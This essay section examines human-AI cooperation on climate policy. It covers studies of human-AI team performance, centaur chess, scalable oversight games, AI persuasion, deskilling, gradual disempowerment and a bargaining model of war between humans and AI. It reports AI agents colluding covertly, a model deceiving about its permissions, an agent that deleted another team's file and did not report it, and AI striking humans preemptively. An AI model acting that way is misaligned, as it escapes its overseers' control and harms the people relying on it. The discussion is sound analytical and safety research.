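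A person working with a weak superintelligence would usually be the weaker partner, and most pairs like that would be expected to do worse than the AI alone. However, nearly all the experiments had the person and the AI do the same job. Only three gave each of them a separate part in advance, and those showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance. Pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone when they had to choose from a fixed set of options. Their results relative to that partner were significantly better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Work on a climate policy involves both kinds of task, since somebody has to draft the options before anyone can choose one.

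The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone. This is a serious gap, because people hope weak superintelligence will help with such tasks.

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that newer systems might work better with people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since tested this in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did 0.53 better than people alone but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most researchers still don't measure the AI by itself.

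Pairs that divided the labour came closer to synergy in the new analysis, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Dividing the labour may not be the cause, since those experiments could differ from the rest in other ways. The agents may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks missed. But the overall pattern has now appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies, with different kinds of AI.

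### When overriding the AI helps

A good AI is hard to improve on. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 per cent right, a person gets 70 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI is wrong on 100 questions, and the person is right on 70 of these. But the person is wrong on 270 of the 900 questions that the AI gets right. They therefore disagree on 340 questions, and the AI is right on 270 of them, or 79 per cent.

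If the person overrules the AI every time they disagree, the pair gets 700 answers right, the same as the person alone, because the person corrects 70 of the AI's errors but introduces 270 new ones. Overruling helps only if the person is selective. Correcting 40 errors while introducing 20 raises the score from 900 to 920, but correcting 40 while introducing 60 lowers it to 880.

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and *i* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair's accuracy is *p*(1 − *i*) + (1 − *p*)*c*. This is higher than *p* only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pi*, which means *c*/*i* must be greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the person must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

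As the AI improves, the requirement gets stricter and meeting it helps less. The last column below shows how many errors the same person could correct by overruling the AI only when it was wrong.

| AI's accuracy | How many times likelier the person must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one | Most errors the person could correct in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 175 |
| 90% | 9 | 70 |
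| 99% | 99 | 7 |

A person who is less accurate than the AI overall can still contribute, but only if they know when the AI is wrong. A town planner who knows that the AI's flood map is out of date should overrule it about flooding in that town, and perhaps about nothing else. In the bird experiment, the AI was wrong about 27 pictures in every 100, and a person and the AI together got 17 more right than the AI did alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors. With the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected.

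A recent experiment shows that people can still add something to an AI that is better than they are. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent of the problems right, which was better than the average person, but people working with it did better still. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got only 39 per cent right but still raised people's scores by 16 points on average, compared with 24 points for GPT-4o. The pairs' answers did not simply follow the AI's, so people were contributing knowledge of their own. But GPT-4o is an old model, and people had room to help because it failed to solve 29 per cent of the problems, whereas a weak superintelligence would fail on far fewer.

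So far the calculation has assumed that the person and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If the person is also wrong about all 100 questions the AI gets wrong, they can't correct any of its mistakes, and every override does harm. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes this overlap in its mathematical model of teams, along with people's ability to tell when they are right. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI may share mistakes because they rely on the same literature, data and assumptions. If a climate economist agrees with an AI that learned from the economist's own field, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

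The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in medicine or bail decisions, a rare mistake can be extremely harmful, so a person who prevents a few of these may be worth having even if average accuracy falls. Suppose a reviewer introduces 20 errors that cost $1,000 each and prevents one that would have cost $1 million. The reviewer makes the pair less accurate but saves $980,000. This is a good reason to keep a human veto over irreversible decisions, as long as the reviewer can recognise a disastrous error.

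### The shrinking human share in chess

Chess is an example of a partnership between people and machines in which the machines improved over several decades. Like Vinge, the former world champion Garry Kasparov was interested in mixed teams. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he describes wanting to combine the best of human and machine play by having the two play as partners. Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" tournaments, which people could enter with or without a computer and computers could enter alone. The mixed teams became known as centaurs.

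The best-known result came in 2005, when two American amateurs using three computers at once won a tournament against grandmasters who had computers of their own. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs made up for their weaker chess by being better at directing their machines to look deeply into a position. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur team consistently took first place in these tournaments, although chess programs were already superhuman. People therefore continued to contribute for at least a decade after the computer Deep Blue defeated Kasparov in 1997.

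Winning a tournament is only a rough measure of how well someone plays. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later and stronger program to assess the moves. In a comparison with computers that played alone in the same years, freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the later program's choices. But the teams' average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Their lead over the best programs may therefore have been smaller than the tournament results suggest.

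According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually decided which engine to trust when several disagreed, a contribution that often didn't depend on chess knowledge. Engines later became so strong that this stopped being worthwhile. Choosing between engines became useful again when new ones appeared that worked on different principles, but by then a program made the choice.

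People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any software. In 2016, The Washington Times reported that players had drawn 87 per cent of the games in the latest world championship final. The winner, Leonardo Ljubicic, said that success depended on having the patience to feed the computer more good ideas than your opponent. A later champion, Jon Edwards, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that around 2017 he was still beating opponents by finding opening moves that both people and machines had overlooked, which he then confirmed with a computer.

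Engines based on neural networks changed this within a few years. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now sometimes end without a single win. In one game of his final, Edwards followed a plan too long for the engines to foresee, manoeuvring for 37 moves until his opponent advanced a pawn one square, and the game was still a draw. Draws leave very little room for anyone to show an advantage, but they don't prove that people add nothing, because chess may be a draw when both sides play well.

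Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulations to study why the human share shrinks. They paired a program that imitates a good amateur with one that had taught itself to play without any human games. When they disagreed, a third program, the "manager", chose between their moves. When the partners were about equally strong, a manager trained on the results of their games scored 54 per cent, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 40 per cent for the better partner alone. As the researchers made the self-taught program stronger, the gain shrank and then disappeared.

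However, the weaker partner, the human-like program, still had the better move in a few positions. An idealised manager that could look ahead to see how each choice would turn out still got much better results from very unequal partners, but no realistic manager could identify those positions. The override calculation raised the same difficulty. A person may still be able to help a much better AI, but neither of them may know when.

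Climate policy is harder for an AI than chess, which has fixed rules and a clear result. A chess program can also play millions of practice games. People could therefore keep contributing to climate policy for longer than to chess. Their contribution would also be harder to measure, because nobody can replay a decade of climate policy without the minister's changes.

### Judging advice you could not have produced

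People often recognise a good answer that they could not have found themselves. A crossword, for example, is easier to check than to solve. Mathematical proofs are the best case, because a simple program can check one however clever its author was. Mathematicians could therefore confirm the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it. They didn't have to trust the AI, but they did have to trust the checkers and make sure that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

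A climate policy has no such checker. Suppose an AI recommends a carbon tax of $140 a tonne, a subsidy for heat pumps and a ten-year delay for cement makers. Economists can check the arithmetic and the sources, and ask whether similar taxes reduced emissions elsewhere. But whether this combination is better than the alternatives depends on how companies, voters and other governments will react over decades. If the AI understands those reactions better than the economists do, they may judge its advice by how familiar it looks, and could reject its best advice or accept a bad plan as a result.

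Patients trust surgeons whose methods they do not understand, partly because other patients have recovered. An AI could likewise earn trust through a track record of many short-term forecasts that people can score. That record would be weaker evidence about its long-term advice, especially if the AI has aims of its own and behaves well while people are testing it.

Researchers call supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors "scalable oversight". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, in which one model acted as the overseer and the other tried to get past it, and gave the models ratings like those of chess players. Under this system, a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).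 That is 36 per cent for a gap of 100 points, 24 per cent for 200 and 9 per cent for 400.

A lead in general ability doesn't always produce an equal lead in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues measured the two separately. They also calculated whether it would help to build up oversight in steps, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise a stronger one still. Although every step has to succeed, this often worked better than a single large step, unless the game favoured the model that was trying to get past the overseer.

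Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate across a general gap of 400 points was between 9 and 14 per cent in three of the games, and 52 per cent in the fourth. The fourth game was a debate in which the overseer had to decide which of two sides was right, so 52 per cent is only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Success rates fell further as the gap grew.

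These were simplified games, and all the overseers were AI models rather than people. The researchers had also instructed the stronger models to work against the overseers. A weak superintelligence that shared its users' aims would not do this, so people would only need to catch its honest mistakes. The results still give some support for preferring a modest lead to a large one, since overseers generally did better when the gap was smaller.

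The results also depended on the type of task. In the debate, more capable overseers became better judges, but more capable debaters gained little because their opponents could point out their errors. Governments could apply this by asking one AI to recommend a policy and another to argue against it. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

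### Advisers that are good at persuading

Debate works only if judges respond to good arguments. If an AI can talk people into accepting bad advice, their agreement is not a safeguard. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on AI persuasion with 76,977 adults in Britain. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. The models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

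The average effect was about 9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values, and tailoring the message to the person added less than one point. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Under the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. The false claims were probably a side effect, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

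But a more intelligent adviser isn't necessarily more misleading. Training a model with ten times as much computation made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI had trained them. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same final training, the larger ones were more accurate. The danger depends heavily on what developers train their models to do, and a company that rewards its model for winning people's approval may make it more persuasive without meaning to.

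Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later compared AI with skilled persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue and got about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Practising with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In another test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

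The AI's advantage came from speed and quantity. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that people taking advice from a more capable system could protect themselves by asking for shorter answers and taking time to consider them.

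More worryingly, listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. For the override calculation, this means a person talking with a persuasive AI may be no more likely to reject its wrong answers than its right ones.

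These were online participants discussing issues with a stranger, and five to ten months later the AI's influence had fallen from about 13 points to 2. Officials who consider a policy for a year, with staff to check the claims, should be harder to mislead. But this fading helps less when someone must decide at once, and an adviser that people consult every day can renew its influence.

### Losing the skill to check

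People may also get worse at judging an AI's work because they rely on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after.

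Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to the researchers' comment quoted in The Hospitalist. If using the AI caused the decline, three months were enough to weaken a skill these doctors had practised for years. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season may have had an effect. The range of plausible declines was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

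A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures at first, 39.5 per cent with the AI and 36.3 per cent after losing it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was not significantly different from the first. Experienced doctors stayed at 27 or 28 per cent throughout.

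The Norwegian trial followed the same doctors for longer, but it included fewer doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did few procedures in the last phase. It also measured a slightly different outcome. The two studies show that losing skill is possible but not inevitable. The Norwegian doctors kept examining patients themselves while the AI was on, and the experienced ones gained little from it, so they may never have depended on it.

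People could come to rely much more on a weak superintelligence than they do on today's AI. A doctor still has to hold the instrument during a colonoscopy, but a finance ministry could stop building its own climate models. After ten years, it might have nobody who had ever built one. Hospitals can detect a decline in skill by counting the adenomas their doctors find, but the ministry couldn't count the bad recommendations it missed, so it might not find out that its staff had lost the ability to judge the AI.

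People can also learn from working with a better machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which people improved at board games after exposure to AI that could beat the best players. A ministry could try something similar by having its staff make their own estimates before they see the AI's, then study the differences. This would take time and might not improve any particular decision, but it would keep their skills up.

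### What people supply besides accuracy

All these comparisons assume that there is a right answer. A picture shows one kind of bird or another, and a chess move either helps to win or doesn't. But it makes little sense to say that a voter is right 70 per cent of the time about how much to sacrifice for people who are not yet born. If residents value their view and so turn down a wind farm that would have saved their town money, there is no error to count in the override calculation. The residents know something about what they want, and what they want partly determines whether a policy is good for them.

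An AI might learn to predict people's wishes very well, as the Habermas Machine is already designed to do, but its predictions would not count as their consent. A surgeon who is 99 per cent sure that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, and an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. People who have agreed to a policy, or at least had a fair chance to oppose it, also have more reason to obey it when it costs them money. Climate policies need this kind of support because they have to survive several changes of government.

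People also contribute accountability. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that AI agents suggest changes to software, while people who are answerable for the results have the final say on any change that alters an important decision. These people concentrate on such decisions, which are rare, instead of checking every change, so their workload need not grow as fast as the AI's output. In climate policy, a parliament could decide how far to cut emissions and who should pay, and leave the design of the electricity grid to an AI. This would divide the labour, which the experiments suggest is better than having a person redo the AI's work.

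The division would be imperfect, because technical choices often include political ones. A grid that minimises total cost may leave remote villages with more power cuts. If the AI treats this as an engineering detail, parliament will never vote on it. People would therefore need a way to find out which values the AI had built into its design, so they would still have to judge its work to some extent.

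Consent also means less if people don't understand what they are agreeing to. A minister who signs a 900-page plan unread accepts responsibility for it but contributes little else. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly argues that research should not aim to keep a person "ceremonially" in the loop. If an AI can move opinions by 16 points in one conversation, a government could also use it to produce the consent that is supposed to justify its plan. Rules could help by giving opponents equal access to the AI, or by separating the system that designs a policy from the one that explains it to the public.

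Keeping people in charge when they are less accurate than the AI can cause harm. If a legislature rejects a plan because it has misunderstood the science, more people may suffer from floods and heat. Someone who cares only about results might accept a less democratic process to avoid this. But that argument works only if people know that the AI is both more accurate and aiming at the right things, and they have trouble checking either. Until they can, the power to refuse also protects them if the AI is wrong or has the wrong aims.

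Voters can use this power without being able to check the AI's reasoning. A country could adopt an AI-designed carbon tax for five years and then vote on whether to keep it. By then people would know how the tax had affected their heating bills and whether the promised rebates had arrived. They would know much less about its effect on the climate, and would still have to trust someone else's assessment of it.

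## Would people and AI go on cooperating as the gap widens?

The third premise of the case for working with weak superintelligence is that people and AI keep cooperating as the AI improves. Cooperation could end because an AI has aims of its own and no longer needs people's help. Even if every AI does what its owner asks, companies and governments could leave people out because doing so is cheaper.

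### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. They can strike if it neglects them, but a government whose factories, offices and army ran on AI could ignore a strike.

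Competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. Suppose two companies start at the same size. In one, managers approve every decision, and the company grows by 5 per cent a year. The other lets AI decide and grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, the cautious company has only about a fifth of their combined business. Its managers now control much less of the industry, although nobody has taken anything from them. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on governments and on the people who produce culture.

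Voters might notice and ask the state to protect human jobs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because when people lose influence in one area, they are less able to protect it in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying and on changing public opinion, and friendlier laws then let them replace more workers.

The process could begin during the intermediate stage, while AI still needs people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. Such a team may win business by being fast, even if its human member mostly passes on what the AI wrote. Important work could then reflect values that nobody on the team holds.

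The change may also come with little warning. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that do best with a mixture of people and AI gradually reduce the human share as the AI improves. Where companies do best with only people or only AI, the all-human ones can survive for a long time and then disappear together once AI becomes the cheaper way to produce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military commanders could give up authority in steps too small to detect, and that researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

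A definition of disempowerment would have to allow for delegation that does people no harm. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this because it makes them better, so it would be odd to call them disempowered. A city that lets an AI run its electricity grid could be in the same position, as long as it can take the grid back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. That could happen even while a parliament still debates and votes on energy policy, if nobody in the country knows how to run the grid without the AI.

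### Who would keep power?

The most detailed objections come from *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some of them would still own the capital. If AI earns nothing, all income goes to these owners. If AI earns wages, competition between AIs that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments can tax whatever is left. People with most of the money would also have a lot of influence over culture, because AI would produce culture for them.

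According to the post, the likely result is a few people having far too much power, not everyone losing it. The heads of the leading states and AI companies number in the dozens. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it whether they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to agree to stop. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

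This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it offers little to anyone outside the small group. Wicked problems would also be less likely to be solved, because a few hundred owners who can afford to live wherever the climate is pleasant have less reason to pay for flood defences than a government that needs votes. And shares protect their owners only while courts enforce ownership, and that enforcement depends on the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop needing people.

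The post also suggests that people, with AI's help, could deal with a gradual problem as it appears. Climate change is a reason to doubt this, since it has also been gradual. If a country kept people in charge of its economy and its rivals did not, it would bear a cost that its rivals avoided, like a country that cuts its emissions while others wait.

The post also builds a stronger version of the argument it criticises. In this version, about 20 leading companies in several rival blocs sell AI that does not seek power but is slightly misaligned. It flatters its users and is not fully truthful about where things are heading. Businesses that rely on it do well, and their owners come to believe things that justify what they are doing, such as that an AI is entitled to spend some resources on its own projects. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies, so their share of the economy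 shrinks. The post argues that this is doubtful because AI would have to stay slightly misaligned for years, while millions of AIs working on alignment would probably either fix the fault or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection, that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. Every feedback loop makes matters worse, and no strike, boycott or new political party slows the process. Yet people also act on what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the belief that AI will soon replace people could cause serious conflict before any AI can replace them. Jedlička calls this kind of break a "social singularity". Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could also end useful cooperation with AI, such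 as work on climate policy, as well as harmful cooperation.

### Bargaining with an AI that has other aims

An AI with aims of its own raises a different problem. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, considers AI that has roughly as much power as people, can anticipate what they will do, and has goals that conflict with theirs. Such a conflict could arise because a modern AI learns its goals indirectly during training, and may learn the wrong ones, rather than having them written in by developers. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more resources and fewer restrictions. Goldstein leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than people, since it would have no need to bargain with them, so his analysis applies best to the intermediate stage.

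Most conflicts of interest do not lead to war, and political scientists explain this with a bargaining model. In the model, two sides want the same resources. A war would destroy some of the resources and leave the rest to the winner, so both sides would gain by dividing the resources peacefully.

Suppose that people and AI each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and that the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each side can then expect to get 40 per cent by fighting, which is half of what remains. Any deal that gives people between 40 and 60 per cent is at least as good as war for both sides. More generally, if people win with probability *p* and war destroys a share *d*, people will accept no less than *p*(1 − *d*) and the AI no less than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These minimums add up to 1 − *d*, so the range of deals that both sides would accept is as wide as *d*, the share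 that war would destroy.

The range of divisions that both sides would accept can vanish if they disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 per cent from a war, and no division gives both that much. Goldstein thinks such a disagreement is likely, because a benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of victory and there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from. People may also be overconfident because they find it hard to see AI as an opponent.

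### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides agree on the odds of winning a war, a deal can fail because those odds are about to change. Suppose the resources are worth 100 units a year. The odds are even this year, but from next year the AI will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Both sides care about this year and the next ten. A war would still destroy 20 per cent of each year's resources, and the winner would keep the rest for all 11 years.

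If people fight now, they can expect 40 units a year, or 440 in total. If they make peace, the AI can offer them at most all 100 units this year. From next year, the AI could expect 72 units a year from a war (90 per cent of 80), so it would not let people keep more than 28. Peace would therefore bring people at most 100 + (10 × 28) = 380 units, and they would do better to fight.

An equal split that lasted all 11 years would give each side 550 units, far better for both than war. People would still refuse it, because they could not trust the AI to keep its word once it was stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. The AI might foresee that people would attack and decide to strike first. Goldstein gives a human example of the same reasoning, Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear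 reactor in 1981 to avoid facing a nuclear-armed Iraq later.

The outcome depends on how many years follow the shift. If only one year followed, people could expect 80 units from fighting, and the AI could easily give them more than that in advance. With these numbers, war is the better choice for people only if more than five years follow.

Whether cooperation lasts also depends on how fast the gap widens. Suppose that people's chance of winning a war fell by 5 percentage points a year for eight years, instead of by 40 points at once. The AI could keep the peace in the first year by giving people 80 units. They would begin the second year with a 45 per cent chance of winning, which would make war worth 36 units a year to them for ten years. Added to the first 80 units, that again comes to 440, so they would lose nothing by waiting, and smaller payments would keep the peace in later years.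 Goldstein cites a similar result by the political scientist James Fearon and concludes that sudden jumps in AI capability would be especially dangerous. A modest lead therefore gives little protection if both sides expect it to grow quickly.

Some concessions that people and AI might bargain over would shift power between them. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes less able to resist people's next demand, and people who let an AI improve itself become less able to resist its next demand. This makes compromise hard, since even a limited right to self-improvement gives the AI some additional power.

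A war might also be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's civilians or refrained from using gas, because each had something similar to lose. AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side then does better by showing restraint only if the other is more than 50 per cent likely, in its view, to show it too.

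The model's weakest assumption is that "humanity" and "AI" are two united parties. Rival companies build AI systems for rival customers, and some people would side with an AI that made them rich. Goldstein replies that AIs could learn to act together in stages, from strikes to shared funds to a police force of their own, and that civil wars need less organisation than wars between states. Some AI agents already cooperate against their developers' wishes. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked together in the run-up to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, though this is still far from forming a government. For now, people can also switch a model off, which is easier than going to war. Doing so will become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI.

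### Trade and legal rights

Goldstein wants people and AI to trade because a side that profits from peace has more to lose by breaking it. Trade can benefit both even if the AI is better at everything, through what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 20 engineering reports or use a robot to inspect four bridges, while a person can write one report or inspect one bridge. In the time each takes to inspect a bridge, the AI could write five reports and the person only one. If the AI gives the person three reports in exchange for an inspection, each ends up two reports better off than if they had not traded.

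The gain can disappear as the AI improves. If a better robot lets the AI inspect 20 bridges an hour, an inspection takes it only as long as writing one report, and it has no reason to hire the person. Dealing with people also takes time. Even with the original robot, the AI would gain nothing if explaining the job and checking the result took it as long as writing four reports.

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this comparison is misleading. Ants could do useful jobs for us, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach. We don't employ them mainly because we can't explain the job to them or agree on a price, whereas people and AI can talk to each other. Horses are a more worrying comparison. People could direct horses well enough to employ them for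 thousands of years, but stopped when engines did the same work for less money.

A stronger party may also take what it wants instead of paying for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that people can switch off an AI without legal rights or take whatever it produces, so it has little to lose by attacking. People know this, so they have a reason to attack first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

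Salib and Goldstein would give AI the rights companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Economic rights would allow people and AI to make many small deals over time, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones. The purpose of these rights is to keep people safe, so the argument works whether or not AI has feelings.

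In the bargaining model, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war would keep to an equal split only if war would destroy at least 44 per cent of everything at stake, including future trade. If the AI were certain to win, the largest share that people could keep without a war would be *d*, the share that war would destroy. Goldstein accepts that *d* shrinks as the gap in power grows. Rights are therefore a better safeguard against weak superintelligence than against strong superintelligence. They might last somewhat longer if AIs relied on the same property law in dealing with one another and did not want to undermine it.

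Rights for AI could also weaken people's protection against gradual disempowerment. The argument that people will keep control because they own the capital depends on AI owning none. AIs allowed to keep their wages could invest them, and after some decades might own more than people do. Governments could tax AI heavily to prevent this, but the more they took, the less AI would lose by breaking the peace.

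Goldstein's other suggestions include better measurement of what AI can do, votes for AI in democratic states, and a territory for AI in a place such as Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but this concession would also shift power toward AI by giving it a base that people could not easily switch off.

### Would alignment remove the problem?

If AI wanted what people want, the two would have nothing to fight over, and it might even make sense to give AI more control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls people selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand over decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

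But an AI aligned with one user could still act against other people's interests. It could help a mining company weaken climate laws, for example, if the company wanted that. If every company and ministry had an obedient AI, their conflicts with one another and with the public would continue, with more capable assistants on each side. Alignment would rule out a revolt by AI, but it would not by itself stop the competition that leads organisations to leave people out.

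A commenter in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would solve this. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and helps them do it. People could then reverse their disempowerment, but someone would still have to decide to correct the AI. A company might choose not to if it would lose customers as a result.

People may also not know what to ask for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that it would be hard to give sensible instructions to an AI whose intelligence far exceeded ours, even if it were willing to follow them. This should be less of a problem if the AI were only modestly smarter than us, since it could still explain most of the choices it was asking people to make.

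### Does solving hard problems require autonomy?

Alignment might also not last. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* draws on an argument by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that nobody can create human-like intelligence without giving it a high degree of autonomy. Evolution gave people the drive to reproduce, for example, but many choose not to have children. To solve problems that people cannot, an AI must be free to set goals, look for information and compare strategies that nobody has thought of. According to the draft chapter, that freedom necessarily lets it set goals that are bad for people. If so, an AI capable of solving these problems might stop cooperating with people.

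The argument gives too little reason to think that an AI that chooses the steps towards a goal will also choose the goal itself. When Claude searched for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it had to find and pursue many intermediate results, but the aim was always to prove the hypothesis. A chess program also finds plans that no person has considered, but its goal is still to win. These cases show that an AI can be very inventive without replacing the goal that people gave it.

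The argument is stronger for wicked problems, because choosing the goal is part of the problem. An AI told to cut emissions without too much economic harm has to decide how many job losses are acceptable for each tonne of carbon avoided, unless the government has already decided or the AI stops to ask.

An AI that can choose its own steps towards a harmless goal may still break a rule or mislead its users because that is the quickest way to finish. Human societies deal with autonomous people through rewards and punishments, and the draft chapter suggests that AI may need something similar. Until such a system exists, cooperation depends on how developers train their models and whether they hold back the ones that behave badly.

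### How models behaved in 2026

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, confirming that it would not release the model because of its safety results, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had been due in October and could do more complex tasks with less human help. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The evaluations tested whether the model stayed within its permissions and how it reported what it had done.

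Dennett's argument would lead one to expect a model that needed less supervision but was worse at respecting limits. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is evidence against the argument. It has the best result in a public test of whether AI agents cheat, run by the safety-testing company Gray Swan.

The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 settings and checks for reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system, or crosses a boundary, instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

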